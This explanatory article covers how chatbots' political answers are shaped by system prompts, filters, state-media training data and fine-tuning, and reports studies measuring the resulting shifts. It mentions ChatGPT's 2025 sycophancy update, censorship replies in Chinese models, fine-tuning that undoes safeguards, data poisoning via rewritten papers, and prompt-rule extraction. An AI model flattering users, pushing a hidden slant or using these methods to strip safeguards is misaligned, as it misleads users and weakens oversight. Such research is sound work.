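# Can a general-purpose chatbot be tuned to an ideology, and what do content filters do to its answers?

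## How a chatbot's answers are shaped, from training data to the final filter

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek, answers questions on almost any subject, including politics and religion. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how writing continues. A company can steer the answers by choosing the text the model learns from, training the model further on selected examples, placing standing instructions before every conversation, or running separate software that blocks certain questions and answers. Chinese rules make some steering a legal duty by requiring AI services to "uphold the core socialist values", according to *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026). Elsewhere, companies mostly decide for themselves,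 for reasons that range from avoiding offence to promoting a view.

People ask chatbots about politics. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues cite an estimate that about 13% of eligible UK voters may have consulted a chatbot when deciding how to vote. Whether a company can give a chatbot a consistent ideology, and whether users could detect it, depends a good deal on where in the system the company intervenes.

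### One question on its way through the service

When a user types "Should taxes on the rich go up?" in a chatbot's app, the service adds a system prompt before passing the question to the model. This is a set of standing instructions that the user usually never sees. In August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) published excerpts from the prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It supplies news about US export controls from after the model's training and includes an instruction to treat them like any other political topic, giving a fair account without personal opinions. An instruction like that would turn a recommendation on taxes into a survey of the arguments, whereas an instruction to defend low taxes would make the chatbot argue for one side. The best-known case of a company using a system prompt for political ends is xAI's rewriting of Grok's instructions.

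A system prompt is easy to edit, and the change takes effect with the next conversation, but it doesn't always work as intended. In April 2025 an update to the model behind ChatGPT made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to an OpenAI employee quoted by Willison (2025), the company first responded with a new system message, which it put in place overnight. OpenAI separately began restoring an earlier version of the model on 28 April, three days after the faulty update, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic reports that its system prompt substantially changes political answers but calls it "not a foolproof method".

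The company running the app is not the only one that can give instructions. Other businesses build products on the same models and write system prompts of their own, and users can add requests. OpenAI ranks these sources in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither a business nor a user can override, from defaults, which they can. Objectivity is a default, though only an explicit instruction can displace it. A business could therefore have the tax question answered from a party's point of view. For ChatGPT, its own product, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose. (OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.)

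Outsiders can check such promises only as far as companies publish their prompts. Anthropic posts dated versions for its Claude apps. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared two of them and found a long new rule against reproducing lyrics, added within days of news that music publishers were suing the company. He also got the model to describe rules missing from the published text. Anthropic adds these for individual features and does not publish them.

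A content filter may check the question before it reaches the model. The filter is separate software, often a classifier that scores text for categories such as hate or violence and blocks it if a score exceeds a set threshold. The model never processes a blocked question. The tax question would pass the filter on almost any service. Many services then search the web and add what they find to the text the model receives.

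The model now writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible continuations and picks one, usually with some randomness. If it assigns a 60% probability to "yes" and 40% to "no" on a question about taxes, about four in ten users who ask will get a "no".

A second filter may check the answer as the model produces it, so what the user sees can differ from what the model wrote. Ablove and colleagues recorded the traffic between five Chinese chatbots and a browser in March 2025. When they asked Alibaba's Qwen who leads China, its servers sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a warning about inappropriate content. A provider can tighten or loosen such a filter without retraining the model. The filter and the system prompt are both part of the service, so someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose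 weights, the numbers that determine its output, are public) gets neither.

### What made the model

Training sets the weights in several stages. In pretraining, by far the largest, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Ceron and colleagues report that the main pretraining collection for Olmo 3, a model whose developers made its training data public, was 4.05 terabytes. Any views a model has on taxation at this stage can come only from what people have written about the subject and which of those writings the developer kept.

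A pretrained model continues text but answers questions poorly. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on requests paired with good replies, which might include the tax question followed by a balanced summary. Olmo 3's examples came to 3 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of its pretraining data. Next, people or another AI model judge which of several answers is better, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. Anthropic uses a variant it calls character training, which rewards answers that better match written traits, including a wish not to be identifiable as either conservative or liberal.

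In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that fine-tuning and rating change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so there is no separate layer to remove. Lin also argues that the pretrained model was never neutral, because its documents already carried the norms and omissions of the people who wrote and selected them.

| Point of intervention | Who can intervene | Cost | Speed | In the downloaded weights? |
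|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The developer; indirectly, anyone who publishes text in bulk | Very high, a new training run | Months, usually with the next model | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The developer; anyone who has the weights; customers, where the company sells the service | Low to moderate | Hours to weeks | Yes |
| Training on ratings | Mainly the developer; anyone who has the weights | Moderate, plus the ratings | Days to weeks | Yes |
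| System prompt | The provider; businesses building on the model | Almost nothing | The next conversation | No |
| Content filter | Whoever runs the service | Low, plus a check on each message | As soon as it is switched on | No |

Researchers disagree about which stage gives a model its political lean. Ceron and colleagues sorted samples of training documents by political leaning and found more left-leaning than right-leaning ones in every collection. The ratio ranged from about 1.7 to 1 in part of Olmo 3's pretraining data to 6.3 to 1 in its fine-tuning examples. They then compared the documents' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, with those of the models trained on them, and found an average correlation of 0.88. Olmo 3 already leaned in the same direction before any fine-tuning. The correlation is strong, but it rests on eight issues, and nobody altered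 the data to test whether the models' stances would change.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found nearly the opposite. They took two versions of seven models, one only pretrained and one fully trained for chat, and asked which of two countries had acted more justifiably in incidents such as the shooting down of an aircraft. Six of the seven pretrained versions were close to neutral on China. Qwen 2.5 went from no detectable preference to favouring China at odds of about 18 to 1 after Alibaba trained it for chat. In six of the seven pairs, the later training shifted the model towards China if its developer was Chinese and away from China if its developer was Western.

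The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns domestic policy and the other the conduct of states. Pretrained models also answer questionnaires badly, and Bladon and Bent acknowledge that theirs may have preferences that a forced choice does not reveal. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases, supports the importance of pretraining. It found that models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning examples. Still, I think it would be too simple to credit either stage alone.

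 A developer can give a model a strong lean without touching the pretraining data at all.

Training is less precise than editing a system prompt. OpenAI says its models fall short of its own Spec because training lags behind the document, cannot cover every situation, and sometimes teaches the right answer for the wrong reason, so the model behaves unexpectedly in a new setting.

### Refusals, blocks, slant and silence

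When a chatbot will not discuss a subject, the cause may be a trained refusal or a filter block. In a trained refusal, the model itself writes "I can't help with that" because its training made those words probable. A filter can instead stop the question before it reaches the model, or withhold an answer the model has already written. The two can look alike on the screen. Ablove and colleagues found that DeepSeek showed no warning when it blocked incoming questions, and they had to inspect the network traffic to tell these blocks from refusals.

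Researchers can check an open-weight model more directly by running it on their own computers, without the company's filters. Any refusal that remains comes from training. Lin describes DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, as censored both in its weights and by filters in the official app. With closed models, he writes, outsiders cannot tell which restrictions come from training and which come from filters.

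Declining to answer the tax question is also different from giving a slanted answer, such as one that makes only the case for higher taxes. A filter can only remove text, so a slanted sentence has to come from the model, its instructions or the material it retrieved. But a filter that removed answers on only one side would still make the chatbot's answers one-sided overall. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek-R1, also tested DeepSeek-V3 on 10,030 prompts chosen because they tended to trigger censorship in R1. V3 refused outright 48 times and gave 1,296 stock replies that praised China without answering the question, so counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

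Omission is even harder to detect. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the reasoning with the answers on the 99 topics it found were censored most often. For nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more of the sensitive terms than the answer did.

### Measuring a political lean

The most common tool is a multiple-choice questionnaire. The Political Compass Test, publicly online since 2001, has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement. It converts the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one for economic left versus right and one for libertarian versus authoritarian.

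In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the test to eight models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other conditions. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but changing the language alone often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Having a model write a free answer before choosing an option also moved the coordinate. Because the procedure shuffles the order of the options, a model that picks at random scores zero on both axes. A score near zero may therefore mean that a model is moderate or that it barely responded to the content. The smallest models clustered there.

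Other distortions come from the questionnaire format. Models may tend to agree with any statement they are given, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gives this as a reason to collect open answers as well. Questionnaires are also short. Typical voting-advice tools have 20 to 65 statements, according to *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), which instead uses thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments.

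Open answers are closer to ordinary use, but they have to be scored, either by people or by an LLM judge, a language model that applies written criteria. Anthropic's test sends a model 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides and has a judge compare the replies for depth, engagement and evidence. It scores refusals separately from political bias. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. This shows that the judges are consistent, but two models with the same blind spot would also agree. Anthropic also says there is no consensus on how to define or measure political bias.

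The ideological shift is the change in a model's average score on the same test before and after an intervention. It matters more than the model's absolute position for judging whether the intervention worked, because many of the questionnaire's faults affect both scores. Repetition helps with the other faults. Ceron and colleagues, for example, gave a model 72 versions of each statement and repeated each version 30 times.

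### Four tests for "tuned to an ideology"

One partisan answer is weak evidence of an ideology. A chatbot deserves the description to the extent that it meets four conditions.

1. The stance appears on topics that nobody trained or instructed. A model fine-tuned on fifty answers against wealth taxes, which then opposes wealth taxes, may have learned only those answers. If it also turns against rent control, it has picked up something more general. A system prompt can achieve this too. Debevc and colleagues told models to adopt a political persona, sometimes with little more than a label, and the larger models gave distinct patterns of answers across the questionnaire. Not every persona took, however: the authoritarian-left one failed to move most models in the intended direction on social questions.

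2. The stance holds across wordings and languages. A drift of half a point is normal, while a reversal is a failure. In Bladon and Bent's test the French model Mistral disfavoured France when they asked in English and favoured it when they asked in French. (The English figure is shaky, since the model put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers.)

3. The stance survives pushback. A user who replies "I think you're wrong about taxes" should get a defence of the position or a reasoned concession to a new argument. The ChatGPT of April 2025 would have been a poor vehicle for any doctrine, because its system prompt told it to adapt to the user's tone and preference over the conversation.

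4. General ability is kept. Further training can damage skills that have nothing to do with politics, so the model should do about as well at mathematics, coding and factual questions as it did before. This is achievable at least when the aim is to remove a political constraint: Lin reports that groups who edited the censorship out of DeepSeek-R1's weights largely preserved its benchmark scores.

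## Choosing the training data: state-controlled media and removed topics

Developers choose a model's training documents, but most come from the open web, where other people decided what to publish. A government that controls its country's press can therefore affect a chatbot that it neither owns nor regulates. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) went beyond the correlation that Ceron and colleagues found by changing a model's training text to see whether its answers would change. They also searched a real training collection for text that the Chinese state had written or approved.

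### State media in the training collections

Waight and colleagues needed text with a known origin to search for, so they started with 530,694 government-scripted articles that Chinese party and commercial newspapers printed on orders from the central government. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and called the whole set "state-coordinated media". They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training dataset of cleaned web pages with about 189 million documents in Chinese. They counted two documents as a match if their five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2, where 0 means no shared sequences and 1 means the same sequences in the same proportions.

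About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese collection and roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword, while pages about football and the weather stayed close to the average. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread by copying, so a developer who blocked a list of official sites would have kept most of the scripted text.

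State media can make up a much larger share of web data in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages and puts state media's share of Uyghur web data at up to 17.8%.

Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' answers. They picked 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave commercial models the first ten words, and asked for the rest. GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Their training data very probably included this text, but the test can't show how much.

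### From the text to the answers

The ideal experiment would train a large commercial model twice, once with state media and once without, but that costs too much. Waight and colleagues instead took Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets, covering similar topics and the same years, and another on general Chinese web pages. They then gave each version the same fine-tuning in English so that it could answer questions. They used GPT-4o as a judge to compare each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama model without the extra pretraining, and to pick whichever answer was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra pretraining had no effect, each model's answers would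 be picked about half the time.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The unscripted news and the web pages raised the figure less, so the scripts had an effect beyond that of Chinese news about similar events. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model agreed that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democratic country. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese.

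The 80% figure is how often the answers became more favourable, and a slight change counts as much as a complete reversal. The experiment probably also exaggerates the effect. The scripted articles came last in training, when text has a stronger effect on the model, and there was little other Chinese text in the training data to offset them. Waight and colleagues present the result as a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

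The researchers also tested commercial models by comparing their answers in different languages. If a model draws mainly on Chinese text to answer a question in Chinese, its answers about China's government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, translated the answers to hide which language they came from, and had nine research assistants choose the one more favourable to China. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

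An LLM judge found the same gap in other models, and it was wider in the larger ones (84.0% for GPT-4o against 72.6% for GPT-3.5, and 88.2% for Claude Opus against 68.8% for Claude Sonnet). Questions from real users gave similar results. These models are now old, but Waight and colleagues report that the pattern held in the newest models available when the article came out.

Waight and colleagues also tested 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways. The researchers acknowledge that each of their results alone has other possible explanations, but argue that state media control best fits them all.

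Direct control of a model still affects its answers much more than influence through the web does. In the same project, DeepSeek-R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* similarly found that refusals depend more on whether the model is Chinese than on the language of the question.

### One language in two scripts

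Comparing Chinese with English is an imperfect test of censorship, because people writing in Chinese may be warmer towards China for other reasons, and a translated question is never exactly the same as the original. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, avoided the translation problem by comparing Simplified with Traditional Chinese. Mainland China mostly uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong, where writers have had more freedom online, mainly use Traditional ones. The same sentence can appear in either script with the same words and grammar, but computers store many of the characters under different codes, so a model receives different input.

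Ahmed and colleagues gave both versions to seven Western models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, and Llama 3.2. Each request was "Tell me about" followed by a subject, and they repeated it ten times. The subjects included 582 keywords that trigger censorship on the Chinese internet and the names of 500 political prisoners. As a control, they used 491 neutral nouns, which should produce no difference if censorship is the cause.

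Some answers differed sharply between Simplified and Traditional Chinese characters. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT described farming, dance and festivals and ended by mentioning "some tense relations" with Han people. Its answer in Traditional characters described surveillance, camps and genocide.

The statistics are less tidy. Ahmed and colleagues used four measures, and the table gives the results for questions asked in Chinese.

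| Measure | Models that differed between scripts on sensitive subjects | Models that also differed on neutral nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests refused | All except Llama 3.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| How opinionated the answers were | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Resemblance to censored text | GPT-4o, both Gemini models, Llama 3.2 | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2 |
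| Association of subjects with positive or negative adjectives | GPT-4o, both Claude models | Both Claude models, Gemini 1.5 Pro |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that all seven models show censorship bias because each differed on at least one measure. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because they count a difference in refusals in either direction. The models refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified (7,850), which is hard to explain by censorship of the Simplified web.

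The best evidence is the resemblance between some models' answers and censored text. Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish articles in Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. When tested on news articles, it correctly separated Chinese state media from *The New York Times* 91% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4o and both Gemini models gave answers in Simplified Chinese that looked more censored than their answers in Traditional Chinese on sensitive subjects, but not on neutral nouns. For the two Claude models, almost none of the Simplified answers looked censored, while a substantial share of the Traditional ones did.

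So the effect is fairly well supported for some models and doubtful for others. Asking in English for a reply in Chinese reduced the effect in most models but didn't remove it. Ahmed and colleagues also found that smaller models were less affected than larger ones, which is consistent with the wider gaps Waight and colleagues measured in GPT-4o and Claude Opus.

### Influence without intent

All of this can happen without anyone at OpenAI or Google favouring the Chinese government, because developers need vast amounts of text and take what is freely available. State outlets don't depend on subscriptions and often have no paywall. Independent newspapers increasingly charge readers, and some, such as *The New York Times*, have sued to keep their articles out of training data. When many newspapers follow a government script, they print the same phrases, and models learn repeated phrases more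 easily. Censors also delete articles that contradict the script.

China's Publicity Department wrote its scripts for newspaper readers, and Waight and colleagues believe that the influence on models has so far been unintentional. They expect it to be strongest where an institution publishes a lot, keeps its phrasing consistent, and uses a language that is scarce in the training data and mostly confined to one country. They also found signs of a similar effect outside propaganda, in a small study of official vaccination schedules.

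### The Pravda network

Governments that know web text can sway chatbots have a reason to publish text for that purpose. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was already influencing chatbots this way. The network has about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, most of them copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, and they repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers, The Decoder reported. A month before NewsGuard's report, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, had warned that the sites seemed to target chatbots more than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming",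 according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. On 22 April 2025 they entered 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating each one to allow for randomness. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, cited a Pravda site, but only four used the link to support the claim. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, using obscure questions meant to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

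They attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Almost all the citations came in reply to very specific questions, such as ones about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia, where a search would find few other sources. They argue that successful grooming should have produced citations on broad topics too.

The low counts are more convincing than this argument. Grooming and data voids both predict citations on subjects that nobody else covers, because a campaign that floods the web should succeed there first. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, treats the two as one tactic, in which hostile states target data voids. Lawfare also argues that accidental exposure and deliberate manipulation both play a part.

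It is also unclear whether training data influenced these answers. The chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested could search the web, and a link to a Pravda site shows that the search found the page. The model could have given the same answer even if its training data had included no Pravda articles. Removing the site from the search results would immediately fix an answer that relied on them, but would not affect text the model had already learned.

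NewsGuard's one-in-three figure is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary users see. The 5% figure is better, though it rests on 13 questions asked in English on a single day. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest in which no Pravda sites appeared.

Based on the conditions that Waight and colleagues set out, Pravda might have less effect than Chinese state media. Its yearly output is similar in number to the 3.1 million matching documents in CulturaX, but it publishes mainly in English, and models are trained on far more English text from other sources. The same volume could have much more effect in a language with little training text, and a test in English would not detect that effect.

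### Removing a topic

A developer can also leave a subject out of the training data. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks to limit misuse of a model that anyone could download. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The released version's improvement over Kimi K3 was therefore about a sixth smaller than that of the version without the cuts.

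Two things probably explain why leaving material out of its training did not weaken K3.1 Pro more. The model is K3 with a great deal of further training, so the omissions could not erase what K3 already knew. Exploiting a software flaw also takes general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had better conditions for removal because they trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and chose a narrower target, biological knowledge that might help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology that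 offered no answer options, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The filtered models also resisted learning the forbidden subject later, when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of text about it. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

Outsiders can use this difference to tell whether an open-weight model lacks knowledge or has had it suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no dangerous biology in it, undid the circuit breaking. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same fine-tuning. If a model that won't discuss a massacre starts describing it after a little unrelated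 training, its developer hid the knowledge rather than removing it.

A major weakness of filtering, however, is that a model can still use the removed information if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did this well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. A chatbot could likewise find information about a missing political event by searching the web, unless its provider also controlled the search results. Political subjects would also be harder to remove than dangerous virology, which appears mostly in specialist texts. News reports, memoirs, encyclopedias and novels can all mention a president or a war, and a keyword filter that caught every mention would also remove much other material.

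### Facts and views

Views are harder to remove from a model than facts. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on data with toxic text filtered out. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They speculate that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a developer can find and delete, while a propensity such as toxicity or adherence to a set of principles does not depend on particular documents. A political stance seems more like a propensity. Even if a developer deleted every essay in favour of a wealth tax, the model could still produce the arguments for one from text about inequality and public budgets.

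Adding text shifts a model's default framing, as the Llama experiment showed, but the effect is hard to control. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to plant false beliefs by adding biology papers rewritten to be wrong to the training data. This suppressed the dangerous knowledge no better than filtering alone, and the models' scores on it often rose. They suspect that the false papers contradicted one another too much to teach a coherent belief. An earlier trial at Anthropic had succeeded, so the method may work if the papers are written more carefully.

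The slant from state media also varies by language. A model that defends the Chinese government in Chinese and criticises it in English fails the condition that an ideology should hold across languages. A company could remove the difference by translating every question into English internally. Waight and colleagues point out that this would hide the influence of the training text without removing it. Outsiders would also lose the comparison that let them discover the influence.

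Changes to pretraining data also take effect only when the next model is trained, as would Elon Musk's plan to rewrite the data behind Grok. If a government changes its position, its old articles remain in web archives, and the next model will learn from those too.

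## Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on one-sided economics answers

OpenAI lets customers fine-tune copies of its models on their own questions and answers, for example to teach a chatbot a firm's house style or policies. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used this service to test whether fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 200 dry answers about economics would also change what it writes about prisons, parenting and shopping. They were looking for a political shift as a side effect, whereas the maker of RightWingGPT set out to build a right-wing chatbot.

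### The training files

Graham and colleagues wrote 200 technical questions, such as what determines the best tax base, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answer each one in three ways. The right-leaning answer to the tax question is that taxes on capital and profits distort investment, so it is better to tax consumption. The left-leaning answer is to tax capital income and wealth, most of which belong to the richest people. The balanced answer is to weigh efficiency against fairness and the cost of collection. The researchers told Claude to avoid political parties, politicians, culture-war subjects and moralistic talk of fairness or freedom. They read every answer to check that it stuck to economics and was factually defensible, and all the files passed OpenAI's moderation check.

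The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers. Each copy went through its set four times, one example at a time, with a learning-rate multiplier of 2 (a setting that scales how much each example changes the model's weights). The examples contained no system prompt, so nothing in them described the economist whose views the answers expressed.

The researchers also rewrote the economics answers in the friendly tone of a chatbot, and made several smaller sets:

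- Business: 62 questions that a finance department might ask, such as whether to issue bonds or borrow from a bank, with right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers.
- Music: 100 casual questions, with one set of answers in the voice of a country fan and another in the voice of someone who likes hip-hop, pop and indie. A further 150 questions about taste have answers from a classical-music snob and from a defender of popular music.
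- Food safety: 100 questions, with answers from a scientist, from a wellness writer who gets the facts right, and from a wellness writer who gets them wrong.
- Workplace: 50 replies from a human-resources consultant who looks for systemic causes and puts the affected employee first.
- Supplements: 50 sales pitches that cite real research selectively.

### Scoring the shift

After training, the researchers put questions on many subjects to the original model and to each new copy, five times per question. GPT-4.1 then acted as an LLM judge. It rated each answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 100 (strongly left-leaning), and the researchers divided by 100. The calculation is simple:

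ideological shift = mean score after fine-tuning − mean score before fine-tuning

If the mean score on a subject falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the shift is 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15, or rightward. A rise to 0.75 would be a leftward shift of +0.15. The original GPT-4.1 averaged about 0.58 on political and social subjects, slightly left of the neutral 0.50, so a small rightward shift can bring a model closer to the centre.

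### How far the economics answers reached

| Subject of the question | Right-leaning answers | Left-leaning answers | Balanced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Health | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Consumer preferences | −0.18 | +0.16 | −0.01 |
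| Food and drink | −0.11 | +0.14 | −0.01 |
| Technology habits | −0.08 | +0.12 | 0.00 |
| Leisure | −0.05 | +0.13 | +0.01 |
| Hobbies and puzzles (control) | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

The right-economics model moved right in all ten political and social categories, by 0.20 on average, and the left-economics model moved left in all ten by about as much. Both also moved on everyday subjects, but their scores hardly changed on the control questions, which should have no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Both models clearly meet the first condition for an ideology, that the stance should appear on topics outside the training data. However, the researchers trained only one model on each file, so it is unknown how much the figures would vary if they repeated the training.

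The tone of the answers mattered as well as the content. Economics answers with the same arguments in a chatbot's friendly tone produced average shifts of −0.13 and +0.16. The business answers, which discuss pricing and portfolios, produced average shifts of −0.13 and +0.15. The workplace replies moved the model left by 0.15.

Fine-tuning on answers about music also shifted the model politically, at least when the answers had a recognisable cultural slant. The country fan's answers moved it right by about 0.22 on average, slightly more than the economics answers did, and the hip-hop fan's moved it left by about 0.15. The classical snob's answers had no consistent effect, moving the model right on personal relationships (−0.19) but left on the environment (+0.08) and on politics outside the West (+0.10).

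Claude wrote all of those answers. To test whether human writing has the same effect, Graham and colleagues collected 147 questions and answers from three right-leaning American think tanks and 92 from two left-leaning ones. Training on the right-leaning set moved the model by −0.07, and training on the left-leaning set moved it by +0.11. This is a weaker test of whether the slant spreads to other subjects, because the texts are openly political and some of the left-leaning ones cover subjects that were also in the evaluation.

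The food-safety results are harder to interpret. The judge used a different scale for these, from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous). Fine-tuning on accurate advice in a wellness writer's voice raised the model's score by 0.48 on health questions and 0.24 on general science questions. But it also raised the score on hobby questions by 0.27, and fine-tuning on the scientist's answers lowered it by 0.27. The judge was scoring how a text handles evidence, and a model that has picked up a breathy or clinical tone will also use it when answering questions about hobbies. At least part of the effect is probably a change in style rather than in what the model treats as true.

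Fine-tuning on economics also changed the models' answers about physical directions. On questions such as whether to turn left or right at a fork, the original model chose right 45% of the time, the right-economics model 49% and the left-economics model 36%. Their preferences between port and starboard also diverged, but those between east and west did not. Economic views give no reason to prefer port or starboard, so some of the tuning's effect must spread through associations between words, as the researchers suspect for this case.

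### The balanced answers moved the model too

Fine-tuning a model can change its political score even when the training data isn't political. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small open-weight models on eight datasets. Four were political, such as news articles and conversations with American voters, and four were meant to be neutral: film reviews, general chat, mathematics problems and summaries of scientific papers. The researchers then gave the models the Political Compass Test with ten wordings of the instructions, which produced 2,693 completed tests.

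The neutral texts changed the scores about as often as the political ones. Across both axes of the test and all four models, the neutral texts produced a significant change in 26 of 32 comparisons and the political texts in 24 of 32. The wording of the instructions also had a strong effect. Kamal and colleagues point out that reading mathematical formulae doesn't change a person's politics, and they doubt that such tests measure political bias in models at all.

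Their political texts had no common lean (the news articles, for example, came from left, right and centre), so their result does not refute that of Graham and colleagues. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same questions, with opposite answers written in the same academic prose, and the models moved in opposite directions. A general side effect of fine-tuning would have moved both in the same direction.

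There does seem to be such a side effect, though, and the balanced answers help show its size. The next table compares the original GPT-4.1 with the three economics models on several measures. In the forced-choice test, a model picks between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of 159 questions. OpinionsQA has 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys, and the table shows how much closer a model's answers are to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

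| Measure | Original | Right-leaning | Balanced | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift, LLM judge | – | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Left-leaning choices, forced choice | 70% | 42% | 59% | 86% |
| Closeness to Democrats, OpinionsQA | +0.047 | +0.008 | +0.034 | +0.072 |
| Political Compass, economic axis | −8.38 | −4.00 | −3.50 | −10.00 |
| Political Compass, social axis | −8.10 | −6.62 | −5.74 | −9.49 |

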